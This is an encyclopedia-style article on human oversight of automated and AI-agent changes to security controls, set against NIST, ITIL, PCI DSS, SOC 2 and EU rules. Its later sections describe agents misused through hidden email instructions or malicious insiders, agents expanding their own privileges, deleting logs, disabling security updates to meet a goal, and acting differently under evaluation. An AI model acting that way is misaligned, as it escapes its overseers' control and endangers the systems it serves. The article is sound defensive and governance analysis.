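# Human Oversight of Automated Changes to Security Controls

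## Security controls and how organisations manage changes to them

A security control is a setting, rule or mechanism that limits or records what people and programs can do on a computer system. Organisations change their controls constantly as staff come and go, applications need new connections and attackers find new ways in. Change management is the process by which an organisation proposes, assesses, approves, carries out, checks and records changes to its systems. Administrators used to do most of this work by hand, but software now does a growing part of it. This software ranges from short scripts that block a suspicious address to AI agents, which use a language model to choose actions and carry them out through software tools.

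Human oversight of automated changes to security controls means the arrangements by which people authorise, limit or check those changes. Practitioners disagree about how much oversight a change needs, and when. Some would keep AI agents away from security controls altogether. Others would have a person approve each change, approve whole types of change in advance, or review changes after the software has made them.

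### Five examples of a security control

A firewall controls which traffic may pass between networks. Each firewall rule specifies a source, a destination and a kind of traffic, and either allows or blocks it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains in its firewall guidelines (Special Publication, or SP, 800-41) that many firewalls check their rules in order and apply the first one that matches. It advises organisations to block all traffic by default and allow only what they want.

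An access right is a permission attached to an account, such as the right to read the payroll database or to create other accounts. A sign-in policy sets the conditions a person must meet before the system lets them in, such as entering a password and a code from a phone, or using a laptop that the company manages. A threat-detection rule describes a pattern that suggests an attack, for instance one account signing in from two continents within an hour, and raises an alarm when the pattern appears. An audit log records who did what and when, and its settings determine which events are included. The log doesn't block any actions, but investigators have little evidence without it.

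NIST groups these controls together in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy requirements, although they seem varied and different teams often run them. Its examples of "security functions" include setting access permissions, choosing which events to audit and tuning intrusion detection, and its examples of "security-relevant information" include firewall rules. Sign-in policies are not listed by name, but they fit under "configuration parameters for security services". Under SP 800-53, only people or roles that the organisation has specifically authorised may access anything in the group.

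### Loosening and tightening changes

A mistake in a security control can be harder to notice than a mistake in an invoice's layout, which a customer can see and complain about. Changing a control affects what everyone it covers can do afterwards, including people nobody considered when making the change. If the change mistakenly permits too much, everything that worked before still works, so users may not notice the mistake.

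The direction of a change to a security control matters. A loosening change permits something previously refused or stops recording something previously recorded, and a tightening change does the opposite. Opening a port on a firewall, exempting a group of staff from phone-code verification and silencing a noisy detection rule are all loosening changes. Removing a former employee's access rights is a tightening change. Many changes do both. For example, moving a permission from one network address to another tightens access for the old address and loosens it for the new one.

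The wording of a change does not always show whether it tightens or loosens a control. For example, a firewall's first rule might block all traffic from one hostile address, and its second might allow web traffic from anywhere. If someone swaps the two rules, the hostile address can reach the web server, although nobody has added or deleted a permission. A reviewer has to work out what the whole list will do, which is harder than reading the edited line.

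NIST (2021), in its guide to security-focused configuration management (SP 800-128), gives examples of both kinds of mistake. When controls are tightened, a new secure configuration may close a port or stop a service that an application needs, which testing or users then reveal. Controls can be loosened by accident when a technician tries out a new firewall and forgets to take it off the network. If the firewall is badly configured, intruders may get in through it, and finding it requires a scan checked against the equipment inventory. In another example, a newly installed tool quietly changes browser settings on a few workstations and exposes them to attack. These are illustrations, not counts of incidents, but they reflect a general pattern in which people report what they can no longer do but seldom report that they can do more than they should.

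A change that nobody classified as a security change can also loosen a security control. NIST gives the example of an upgrade to a database that supports auditing. The system may stop recording events while the upgrade runs.

Tightening a control can also cause harm, though the harm differs from that of loosening one in who notices it and how soon. Some firewall policies block all ICMP, a protocol that networks use for error messages and diagnostics, and NIST warns that this often causes diagnostic and performance problems. A sign-in policy that is too strict can lock out the administrator who would have to reverse it.

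### One firewall change, from request to rollback

Suppose a manufacturer takes on a new parts supplier, and the supplier's computer has to reach the manufacturer's ordering server. The firewall blocks it, so an engineer asks for a rule that allows encrypted web traffic from the supplier's one address to that one server. This is a small change that loosens the firewall's restrictions.

NIST describes nine steps for handling a change, beginning with the request and its entry in a tracking system. NIST says a request can originate from a security alert, a system scan or a vendor's patch, so software has long had a part in proposing changes. Someone then checks whether the organisation has exempted or approved that type of change in advance. A new opening to an outside company would not normally be exempt or approved in advance.

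Next comes the security impact analysis, in which qualified staff work out what the change would do to the organisation's security. For the supplier's rule, the five parts that NIST lists would go roughly as follows:

1. Understand the change: which machine becomes reachable, from where, and by what route.
2. Identify vulnerabilities, for example by looking up the ordering server's software in the National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known flaws.
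3. Assess the risk, meaning how likely it is that someone would use such a flaw and how much harm would follow.
4. Assess the effect on existing controls. The new route might, for instance, bypass a device that inspects incoming traffic.
5. Plan safeguards, such as patching the server before the port opens.

NIST puts a lot of weight on analysing the security impact of each change. A board that approves forms without this analysis may still save time by keeping the process orderly, but in NIST's view it does not make the system more secure.

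Testing follows, preferably on a network separate from the live one. The results go to a configuration control board, the group that approves changes, which can accept the rule, refuse it or require extra safeguards. Authorised staff then implement the rule and tell the people it affects. At this point, NIST recommends that the administrator add a comment to the rule explaining the reason for it, and copy the rule and comment into a log. The comment may later be the only available explanation for the rule.

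Verification can miss a rule that has been loosened too far, because nothing stops working. The engineer's natural test is to ask the supplier to connect, but the connection would also work if the administrator had typed the rule too broadly and opened the server to the whole internet. NIST advises testing that new firewalls let through the traffic that policy allows and block all other traffic. Somebody therefore has to try to connect from an address that should be blocked. Under the nine steps, the request stays open until staff have confirmed that the change went in correctly.

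After changing a control's rules, the organisation updates its records. The new rules become part of the baseline configuration, the formally agreed description of how the system should be set up, and the old version goes into an archive. The archive allows rollback, which means restoring the configuration that was in force before a change. If the change opened a port, rollback closes it but cannot recover any data that left while it was open.

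Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs. Staff or tools compare the actual settings with the baseline. For each difference, NIST recommends asking who made it, whether it happened in a scheduled maintenance window and whether it matches an approved request. This monitoring is especially important for firewalls because their rules accumulate. NIST observes that a firewall that starts with rules for little more than outbound user traffic and inbound email will probably have far more rules by the end of its first year. If the manufacturer stops using the supplier, the supplier's firewall rule can remain without breaking anything. A periodic review is the most likely way to find it, and NIST suggests that people from outside the usual team carry out some of those reviews.

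### Standard, normal and emergency changes

No board could put every change through this whole process, so organisations sort changes first. The usual scheme comes from ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services. Under ITIL, adding, modifying or removing almost anything that could affect a service counts as a change. IT Process Maps' *Change Management* describes ITIL's three types of change.

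A standard change is a routine, low-risk change of a type that someone has already approved, so each instance needs no new approval. Metro State's *Change Management*, a university's description of the process, lists the requirements as a defined trigger, documented and proven tasks, authority given in advance and, usually, low risk. Atlassian's *ITSM for high-velocity teams*, a page from a company that sells software for this work, gives the example of replacing a failing router with an identical working one. It matters that the new router is identical, because the approval is for a procedure and covers a new instance only to the extent that it resembles the ones the approver had in mind.

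NIST has the same idea under another name. Its examples of changes that an organisation might pre-approve or exempt include vendors' security patches, new antivirus signatures, and the creation or deletion of users. Two of those are changes to security controls. A new signature alters what the antivirus program detects, and a new user account lets somebody in. Pre-approval of security changes is thus an old practice, although escaping the change board does not mean escaping approval: the account-management rule reproduced in FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* still requires named people or roles to approve requests for new accounts. (FedRAMP is the US government's programme for authorising cloud services.)

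A normal change is one that the organisation assesses and approves individually before anyone makes it. The supplier's firewall rule and a data centre move are both normal changes, so the depth of the assessment should vary. Traditionally, a change advisory board examined these proposals, usually a group of technical specialists and managers from the departments concerned. ITIL 4 renamed the practice "change enablement", which ITSM.tools' *Change Enablement in ITIL 4* presents as a move away from gatekeeping and towards faster, safe change. Under ITIL 4, a "change authority" decides whether to authorise a change. According to Metro State's *Change Enablement*, the board may advise on high-impact changes, while ITIL encourages organisations to spread out the power to authorise, for instance through peer review or automated testing. In American federal usage, however, NIST mentions change advisory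 boards alongside configuration control boards as bodies that both review and approve changes, so whether such a board can stop a change depends on which definition the organisation uses.

An emergency change is an urgent change made under a shortened procedure, with full review afterwards. If intruders break into the supplier's network at three in the morning, an analyst closes the port at once and the board hears about it later. NIST asks for the review as soon as is practical and says urgent changes must remain under control in the meantime. It also acknowledges that people commonly change configurations outside the process without an emergency to justify it. ITIL v5 Compass, an unofficial guide to version 5, lists the same three types of change.

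Separation of duties, the rule that whoever proposes or makes a sensitive change may not also approve it, applies to all three types of change. For a normal change, a second person reviews the individual proposal. For a standard change, someone other than the procedure's author must approve the procedure beforehand. For an emergency change, a second person reviews the change afterwards.

### The requirements in NIST's catalogue

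US federal agencies must use SP 800-53 as the baseline for their systems. NIST calls each entry in the catalogue a "control". This use of the word is broader than the one above because many entries are duties for an organisation rather than settings on a machine. The entries contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. Four entries and one addition matter most for changes to security controls.

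CM-3, on configuration change control, is the central control in the scheme. It requires the organisation to decide and document which types of change the process covers, then review each proposed change of those types and approve or reject it "with explicit consideration for security and privacy impact analyses". The organisation must also document the decision, implement what it approved, keep records for a set period, monitor the activity and name a body to oversee it. CM-3 does not distinguish loosening from tightening, though an organisation could do so when it decides which types to cover. CM-6 does favour tighter settings, which should reflect "the most restrictive mode consistent with operational requirements". Deviations need documented approval, and many loosening changes are deviations in this sense.

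The rules an agency sets for its change process affect how quickly it can make changes. Under the U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Configuration Management (CM) Standard* (2025), the change board or its approved alternate meets at least monthly unless the board's own process documents set another schedule. The department keeps records for at least six months and retains at least one earlier configuration for rollback. A monthly meeting suits a planned migration, but a firewall rule needed within days has to go through the alternate or some faster route.

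CM-3(1) is an enhancement of CM-3, marked by the number in brackets, which adds requirements for systems that need more protection. Automated mechanisms must document each proposed change, notify the approvers, highlight proposals that have waited too long, record every change and report completed ones. They must also "prohibit changes to the system until designated approvals are received", whereas CM-3 alone relies on staff to follow the approval rule. The U.S. Department of Education applies CM-3(1) only to high-impact systems, those whose failure would do the most serious harm. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)*, which reproduces the catalogue text as last modified in May 2026, assigns it only to class D, the top class. Changes to middle-tier systems still need approval, but automatic blocking is optional.

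CM-4 requires the organisation to analyse changes for their security and privacy impact before implementing them. According to NIST's commentary, staff with the necessary skills and technical expertise carry out this analysis. FedRAMP applies CM-4 to classes B, C and D, but applies CM-3, which covers formal change control, only to C and D. Under an enhancement, CM-4(2), staff check after the change that the affected controls still work as intended. The U.S. Department of Education requires an evaluation of security impact even for emergency changes.

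CM-5 governs who can make changes. An organisation must "define, document, approve, and enforce physical and logical access restrictions" on them. NIST SP 800-128 calls these restrictions the enforcement side of configuration management, because without them nothing prevents a person from bypassing the process. The restrictions can be permissions, workflow software or change windows (set hours outside which nobody may alter the system). A stronger version, CM-5(4), requires two qualified people to approve and implement a change to components that the organisation selects. No FedRAMP class includes CM-5(4), so each organisation decides for itself whether to adopt two-person control.

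AC-5, the entry on separation of duties, requires the organisation to identify which duties need separating and to set up access rights to match. It does not explicitly bar the proposer of a change from approving it, though it is commonly applied that way. NIST's commentary does say that the people who administer access controls should not also administer the audit functions. Someone with both jobs could grant an improper permission and then erase the record of it. Separating duties is meant to make abuse require at least two people acting together.

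Companies outside the US government have similar duties under other names. Open Security Architecture's *CM-03 Configuration Change Control* maps CM-3 to clauses in dozens of frameworks, including ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's rules. The mapping shows that these clauses address the same topic, but not that their requirements are the same.

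### What a reviewer can inspect in advance

All these procedures assume that someone can inspect a change before it happens, or at least inspect the software that will make it. How much they can inspect depends on the kind of software.

Fixed automation is a script or rule engine that responds to each input in a way someone specified in advance. A typical rule might block an address for an hour after twenty failed sign-ins from it within five minutes. A reviewer can read the rule and know every change it could make, but not which inputs will arrive. An attacker may be able to choose those inputs, for example by deliberately failing to sign in twenty times from an address that a whole office shares, so that the rule blocks everyone there.

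When monitoring finds an unauthorised change, NIST prefers automated tools to manual repair because they act immediately. Its examples include quarantining an unregistered device, blocking insecure protocols and rolling the change back. Rolling back can cause harm if the change was legitimate but not yet recorded. If the analyst who closed the supplier's port at three in the morning has not yet recorded the change, a tool that restores the baseline will open the port again. A careful reviewer could have predicted this from the rule alone.

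When an organisation keeps its configuration as reviewed code, it writes the settings it wants in text files, stores them in a system that records every edit, and has a tool apply them. The author of a change submits an edit, and a reviewer sees the old lines beside the new ones before anything takes effect. For the supplier's rule, the edit might be a single added line with an address, a port and a server. The reviewer sees the exact change, whereas with fixed automation they see a general rule. Programs can check the same lines for forbidden settings before a person reviews them. The files describe the system as it should be, so they don't show changes that someone may have made to the live system by hand.

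A reviewer can learn less in advance about what an AI agent will do than about what a script will do. The reviewer can inspect the agent's instructions, tools and access rights and test it on practice tasks, but cannot inspect its response to next week's request, because the model will generate that response when the request arrives and might generate a different one on another day. An agent told that the supplier cannot reach the ordering server might add the narrow rule that the engineer wanted, open the port to everyone, move an existing rule up the list, or discover that the server had crashed and leave the firewall alone. The only firm limit that a reviewer can set beforehand is what the agent's account has permission to change, so the access restrictions of CM-5 are more important for an agent than for a script.

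The three can also work together. An organisation can allow an agent only to submit edits to configuration files, so the reviewer again has exact lines to read and the change waits until somebody has read them. If the agent can change the firewall directly, there is nothing to read until the rule is live, and change-management rules that assume somebody reviews a proposal first become harder to apply.

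## How change-management rules apply to AI agents

Suppose the manufacturer gives the parts supplier's request to an AI agent. Most of the usual procedure still works if the agent only drafts the firewall rule. But if the agent also has an account on the firewall, each step relies on assumptions about engineers that may not hold for software.

| Requirement | What satisfies it when an agent is involved | Assumption that may fail |
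|---|---|---|
| Named requester | The agent's own account, recorded with the person or alert that set it to work | One account stands for one person who can answer for the request |
| Impact analysis | Findings that someone can check against evidence the agent did not write | Whoever wrote the justification looked into the matter first |
| Approval | A decision on the exact change, by an approver the agent cannot control | The approver has time to read, and the change stays the same afterwards |
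| Restricted access | Permission for one task, which expires and which the system checks at each action | The account holder will use judgement about when to use a permission |
| Record | A log that the changed system writes and the agent cannot edit | The name in the log shows who decided |
| Later review | Comparison of live settings with approved ones, at a pace that matches the volume of changes | Changes are few, and a reviewer can find out why each one happened |

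The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with five other cyber agencies, recommends handling agents within existing security frameworks. It also warns that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always carry over to agents.

### Naming the requester

A change request names a person who can explain the change and answer for it. When an agent files the request, it could name the colleague who wrote the ticket, the team that runs the agent, or the agent's own account. Sometimes a monitoring alert started the agent and nobody asked for the change. A usable record therefore needs to identify the agent, the instruction or alert it was acting on, and the team responsible for the agent.

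If an AI agent opens a port through an engineer's account, the change log shows that the engineer did it. If five agents share one key, the log can't show which one made a change. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to give every agent a distinct identity with its own keys, and advise operators to keep a registry of agents and refuse access to any not in it.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) allows shared accounts only in exceptional circumstances, for a limited time and with management's explicit approval. Even then, every action must be attributable to an individual user. Letting an AI agent routinely use an administrator's login would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

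A registry helps only if it is complete. In an April 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey reported by TechInformed, 82% of enterprises had AI agents in their systems that they had not known about. The security company Token Security commissioned the survey, and the figure covers agents of every kind, most of which may never change a firewall. Still, it suggests that many organisations could not yet list every agent that might request a change.

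Even a properly registered agent can act for the wrong person. In one of the six agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install patches. A malicious insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch everywhere and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow both. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which a trusted program uses its authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it.

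The remedy is to check the requester's authority as well as the agent's. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating business agents, uses the term "standing" for the authority that a user, agent or approval chain holds at a particular time. For the supplier's rule, this check would mean that the agent could open the port only if its account had the right to do so and the person behind the ticket was entitled to ask.

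### Impact analysis when the agent writes the justification

An agent can produce a security impact analysis in seconds, with each of NIST's five parts filled in, and the text will read well whether or not the agent checked anything. A careful analysis is some evidence of careful work when an engineer writes it, because writing one takes effort, but it is little evidence when an agent does.

A second weakness is that the same model writes both the change and its justification. If the agent has mistaken the test server for the ordering server, it will write a rule that opens the test server and explain in its analysis why opening it is safe. The rule and the analysis will agree, so comparing them won't expose the mistake. The same happens if an attacker has hidden instructions in the supplier's email and the agent follows them.

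Reviewers need evidence that the agent didn't write. For a firewall rule, this could be a list of the machines the change makes reachable, computed from the full rule set, or the result of a connection attempt from an address the firewall should block. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend monitoring that flags discrepancies between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour, and independent systems that compare its reports with the logs. They also want agents to show where the key parts of a response came from, which would let a reviewer check a server's address at its source instead of trusting the agent.

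An accurate reason for a change can still leave out its effect on security. The agencies describe an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime that turns off security updates to avoid restarts. Its stated reason, fewer interruptions, would be true. PCI DSS requires the reason for a change and its security impact as separate items, which is useful here because a good answer to one could otherwise be mistaken for an answer to both.

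The analysis also includes testing, but an agent can act differently each time it gets the same prompt. The agencies attribute this to randomness in the model, differences in its context, and changes in its environment. If a team tests an agent's rule on a separate network and then asks the agent to do the job again on the live firewall, the live rule may differ from the tested one. The team can avoid this by saving the rule the agent wrote, testing it, and applying that exact text to the live firewall.

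Testing the agent itself, rather than a particular change, gives only an estimate of how often it goes wrong. An agent that makes a bad change once in 200 requests, at random, would get through 50 test requests without a mistake about 78% of the time (0.995 to the power of 50). If it then handled 200 requests a day, it would make about one bad change daily. The estimate may also be too low, since the agencies warn that agents can behave differently during evaluations.

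### Approving a change that an agent may alter

People often approve a description of a firewall change, such as "let the supplier reach the ordering server", rather than the exact rule. That is enough when the engineer making the change understands what the approvers meant and would come back to them if the plan changed. An agent may meet an error after approval, revise its plan and try a broader rule that still fits the description. To prevent this, the approver has to approve the exact rule, and the tool that applies changes has to reject anything else. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend cryptographic signatures on authorised commands, which would let the firewall's management software detect an altered rule.

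Approvals can also become outdated. Some systems check an agent's permissions once, when it starts, and rely on that result from then on. In another scenario from the guidance, an attacker takes over a scheduling component in a customer-support system, and the agent keeps using old authorisations to run account-management functions that should require a new check each time.

A high volume of changes also makes approval harder. If an agent submits 300 changes a day and a reviewer spends two minutes on each, the review takes ten hours. The organisation then has to hire more reviewers, slow the agent down, or spend less time reviewing each change. An approver's name on a form doesn't show which of these the organisation chose.

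An agent's speed also makes it easier for a large change to be approved in small pieces. Forty requests, each opening the ordering server to one outside address, might all look reasonable to people approving them one at a time, but together they open the server to a whole outside network. An engineer could do this too, but it would probably take weeks, and the engineer might have to explain the pattern to a colleague. An agent could do it in an afternoon, so the approval process needs to track the cumulative effect of requests. For example, once a set number of outside addresses can reach a server, the next request could go to a more senior person.

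Separation of duties depends on accounts being separate. If an agent runs under the login of an engineer who is also an approver, it could submit a request and approve it without a second person being involved. The software that enforces the rule would still treat the account as properly authorised at both steps.

### Permission to make changes

Organisations often give administrators more access than their daily work requires and rely on them not to misuse it. Doing the same with an AI agent is riskier. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate this with a procurement agent that has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation reviews the agent's permissions only when deploying it. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and alters contracts and approves payments. Because these actions come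 from a trusted account, they look normal in the audit log, which delays detection.

They advise limiting each permission to particular resources and operations, using credentials that expire when the job ends, and checking identity and authorisation again at every request. For the supplier's rule, the agent might have standing permission to read the rule list and submit edits. To apply the edit, it would need a separate credential, valid for ten minutes after approval.

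PCI DSS has comparable requirements for the accounts that applications and systems use. Companies must give these accounts only the privileges they need and review the accounts periodically. They must also protect the files from which firewalls take their settings, including infrastructure as code, against unauthorised access. The standard therefore still applies to an agent that can edit only configuration files. If a tool automatically applies whatever is in the file, an agent that can write to the file can in effect change the firewall.

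An agent that administers access rights can also expand its own. The six agencies say that organisations should prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. This has to be a technical restriction, because an agent might misread an instruction, or an attacker might manipulate it into ignoring one.

### Records and later review

More logging doesn't necessarily produce a better record. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents generate very large logs, much of them repetitive or loosely structured, and that an agent's tools may operate outside the monitoring system. An agent may also start other agents for parts of its task, and the operator doesn't always see them. The firewall's own log may be a short list of rule changes, while the reasons for them are recorded elsewhere in thousands of pages.

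A useful record of a change to a security control would contain the exact old and new settings, the instruction the agent received, the model version, the authority the agent relied on and the decision to allow the change. It should also include the agent's explanation, labeled as the agent's own account, because the explanation doesn't establish what caused the action.

Sure makes a related distinction between logs, which can prove what happened, and proof that a control held before the action took effect. *CAGE-1* proposes a "receipt" for each attempted action, covering identity, authority, policy, evidence and outcome. Evaluators could replay the attempt after a policy or approval changes and check whether the result changes as it should. Replay works well for a policy check, a program outside the AI model that accepts or rejects changes by fixed rules. It works less well for the model,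 which might propose something else the second time, so the record has to include the model's original output.

People who review changes later face the same volume as those who approve them. PCI DSS requires a review of firewall configurations at least every six months and suggests more frequent reviews when there are many changes. An agent that made 50 changes a day would make about 9,000 in six months. Nobody would read them all, but a reviewer could still check whether each rule in force has a current business reason. PCI DSS allows automated methods for this check.

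This kind of review misses temporary changes. If an agent opens a port at noon and closes it at one, the configuration looks correct in the evening, even though an attacker may have used the port while it was open. Only the change log or the traffic log would show that it had been open. People can also make short-lived changes, but software can make many of them without noticeable effort.

### What the rules demand of an approver

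None of the main texts below requires a person to approve every change to a security control, though PCI DSS calls for people in some cases. The texts differ on whether the approver must be independent.

Companies that handle payment-card data must follow **PCI DSS 4.0.1**. Under Requirement 1.2.2, every change to network connections and firewall configurations must go through the change process in Requirement 6.5.1. That process requires a reason for the change and a description of it, documentation of its security impact, "documented change approval by authorized parties", testing, and a procedure for returning to a secure state if the change fails.

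"Authorized parties" could include a program, if the company has authorised it. But in the guidance beside the requirement, the PCI Security Standards Council advises that "individuals" with suitable authority and knowledge should approve changes. Its guidance on permitted services and ports adds that approvers should be independent of the people who manage the configuration. This guidance explains good practice and does not add to the requirement. On the strict wording, a firewall change therefore needs an authorised approver, and the standard recommends that the approver be human and independent.

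Other parts of the standard are more definite. The privileges that users receive must be approved by "authorized personnel", which means by people. Users may alter the security controls on laptops and similar devices only if management authorises it case by case and for a limited period. A company that approved in advance everything an agent might switch off would probably not meet that rule.

An agent that changes a firewall directly also has to leave records that let assessors trace each change back to its approval. Assessors pick changes from the live configuration and look for the matching approvals, so a change without a record counts against the company even if the new rule is sensible.

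**SOC 2, criterion CC8.1.** In a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines a service provider's controls. No general law requires one, though customers often do. Under CC8.1, the company should authorise, test, document, approve and implement changes in line with its objectives. The criterion doesn't require the approver to be human or independent of the requester. Under CC6.3, a separate criterion on access rights, companies should consider segregation of duties.

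This leaves much to the company and its auditor. The AICPA, the American accountants' body that sets the criteria, acknowledges in its *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) that applying them requires judgment. In practice, the auditor tests the controls the company has described. If the company has written that a manager approves every firewall change, an agent's unapproved change is a failure of that control, even if CC8.1 might have allowed it. A company that wants a policy check to approve some changes would have to include that in its description and show that the check works.

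Article 17 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) is binding law for banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU, apart from some smaller ones that follow a simplified scheme. It covers all changes to software, hardware, firmware, systems and "security parameters". Firms must verify that a change meets security requirements, identify its effect on existing security measures and set out how to abort it or recover from it.

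Article 17 is stricter than PCI DSS about independence because it requires the functions that approve changes to be independent of those that request and implement them. An agent may therefore request and implement a change if an independent function approves it. Article 17 does not require the approver to be human. The regulation's article on identity management mentions "natural persons and systems", so its drafters considered systems at least there.

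An automated approver would still have to be independent, which depends partly on who runs it. If the team that operates the agent also writes and can change the policy check's rules, the firm probably does not have an independent approving function. A supervisor might be easier to satisfy if the security department owned the check. This is an interpretation of the text, and firms would need to check it with their supervisors before relying on it.

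Article 17 allows a firm to make emergency changes with adequate safeguards and to document, reassess and approve them afterwards. It has no separate rules for standard changes, so a bank that approves a type of change in advance must still be able to show that each instance meets the requirements for "all changes".

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article generally doesn't require a person to approve each action, but for certain remote biometric identification systems, two people must verify a match before anyone acts on it.

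Most agents that change firewalls or access rights probably fall outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure, but its recitals exclude components meant solely for cybersecurity. An agent that also operates the infrastructure might be covered. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 was to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest. The current consolidated text gives the date in force.

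### The guidance from six cyber agencies

The clearest call for human approval comes from non-binding joint guidance that CISA, the US government's civilian cyber agency, announced on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). CISA wrote it with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies support their recommendations with invented scenarios rather than incident data, so readers have to rely on the agencies' expertise.

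The general advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. A person must first approve any high-impact action an agent could take, such as a system reset, network egress (traffic leaving the network) or the deletion of critical records.

Those examples don't include firewall rules or access rights, so operators have to classify these actions themselves by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A rule that lets a database send data to any outside address would surely count as high-impact, since it permits egress and the data can't be retrieved once sent. The supplier's narrow inbound rule is less clear, and careful operators might classify it differently.

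The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners state that a system's designers or operators must decide when an action needs human approval, and must not delegate that decision to the agent. An organisation can easily delegate it by accident if it requires approval for high-impact changes but lets the agent fill in the impact field on the request form. It would be safer to base the classification on facts that another program can read from the change, such as whether it opens a port to the internet.

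The agencies recommend that organisations quarantine requests to delete logs until a person has reviewed and approved them. They also recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs at all. In the malicious insider scenario, the patch would go ahead, but the instruction to clean up the firewall logs would wait for a reviewer, who might ask why an ordinary user wanted that.

The recommendation covers requests to delete existing records. A request to stop recording certain events in future can hide just as much, but an operator following the guidance to the letter could let it through, so it makes sense to quarantine both kinds of request.

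The agencies accept approval by several AI agents for moderate-stakes actions, but want human approval as well for high-stakes ones. They also don't regard the current limits as permanent. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep exploring AI for cyber security, starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before expanding agents' autonomy and privileges. It still advised human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions.

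### NIST's control overlays for agents

US agencies and many companies would prefer guidance on this to follow NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue they already use. NIST has a project to provide it through overlays, which adapt the catalogue to a particular kind of system. An overlay selects controls, modifies or supplements them, and can fill in the blanks that the catalogue leaves to each organisation.

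NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* began as *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, with a concept paper in August 2025. NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". After the change, the project's page listed five proposed use cases, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together, but offered no overlay for either. The only draft was an annotated outline from January 2026 on predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify, such as those that screen loan applications.

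NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes agents as systems that make decisions and act "with limited human supervision". The future overlays would have to reconcile such agents with controls whose commentary assumes qualified staff. Until NIST publishes the overlays, an organisation must decide which of an agent's changes CM-3 covers, who or what may approve them, and what the agent's account may alter under CM-5.

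## The case for forbidding AI agents to change security controls

The strictest limit an organisation can set is to bar an agent's account from changing any security control. Under this ban, the manufacturer's agent could still read the firewall rules, find out why the supplier can't connect and draft a new rule. An engineer would then have to enter the rule under their own account and take responsibility for it. With human approval, by contrast, the agent's account has permission to make changes, but a person decides each time whether the agent may use it.

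Parts of this position already appear in official guidance and in commercial products. The six cyber agencies want organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and Microsoft doesn't let its customers give agents its most powerful administrative roles. Both restrictions are much narrower than a complete ban, and the case for a ban is much stronger for some changes than for others.

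### The reasons for a ban

The argument starts from the principle that a system should not be able to change a control that constrains it. Suppose a firewall rule stops the manufacturer's agent from sending data to outside addresses. The rule exists in case the agent makes a mistake or follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email. If the agent can edit the rule, the same mistake or attacker can remove it, so the rule holds only while the agent is working correctly and doesn't need to be restrained.

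This principle doesn't cover every change to a security control. The supplier's rule governs traffic between the supplier and the ordering server. If the agent never sends anything by that route, editing the rule wouldn't free it from any limit. Supporters of a wider ban can reply that an agent can often use its power over other people's controls to escape its own limits. For example, an agent that can create accounts can create one with more rights than its own and then use it. This is a good argument for access rights, but a weak one for a rule that raises an alarm when somebody signs in from two continents.

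The case for a wider ban therefore rests mostly on how much harm an agent can do by wrongly loosening a single control. If an agent puts the wrong price on an invoice, the company loses at most the value of that invoice. If it opens the ordering server to the internet, anyone can use the opening until the company finds the mistake, and undoing the change won't recover stolen data.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent saves $50 of staff time on each firewall change, and that a wrongly opened port costs $1 million on average. If engineers never made this mistake, the agent would have to make it less than once in 20,000 changes for the savings to cover the losses. A team would need about 60,000 tests in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the rate was that low, and would have to start again whenever the supplier released a new version of the model. Few teams could run that many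 realistic tests.

Human engineers also open the wrong ports, so the harm from mistakenly loosening a control justifies a ban only if agents make such mistakes more often than the people who would otherwise do the work, or make mistakes that are harder to catch. The argument therefore depends heavily on agents' measured error rates, though supporters of a ban can fairly ask for those measurements before anyone gives agents permission to make these changes.

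A ban is also easier to enforce and audit than a rule that depends on judgement. An auditor can list the accounts that belong to agents and check whether any of them can edit the firewall. Any firewall change logged under an agent's account is a breach, however sensible it was. If people approve changes case by case, the auditor has to pick a sample, find the approvals and judge whether the approvers understood what they were approving. The advantage disappears when an organisation can't list its agents or lets them work under engineers' logins.

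### Four different bans

People who want to forbid agents to change security controls may have different restrictions in mind. The table applies four of them to the supplier's port, which an engineer asked to have opened and an analyst later needed to close during an attack.

| What the agent may not do | Open the supplier's port | Close it during an attack | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change any security control | Refused | Refused | People have to make every routine and urgent change |
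| Make a loosening change | Refused | Allowed | Something has to work out the direction of each change |
| Hold a high-privilege role | Allowed, if a lesser role covers it | Allowed, if a lesser role covers it | Lesser roles can still change important controls |
| Change its own permissions or logs | Allowed | Allowed | The agent may reach its own limits indirectly |

A ban on all security changes has to define what counts as one. Changes to firewall rules and access rights clearly do. A database upgrade that interrupts auditing is a security change only in its effects, and an agent that handles database upgrades could make it without changing anything labelled as security. For the ban to be effective, an organisation also has to keep agents away from database upgrades, or check afterwards that the controls still work.

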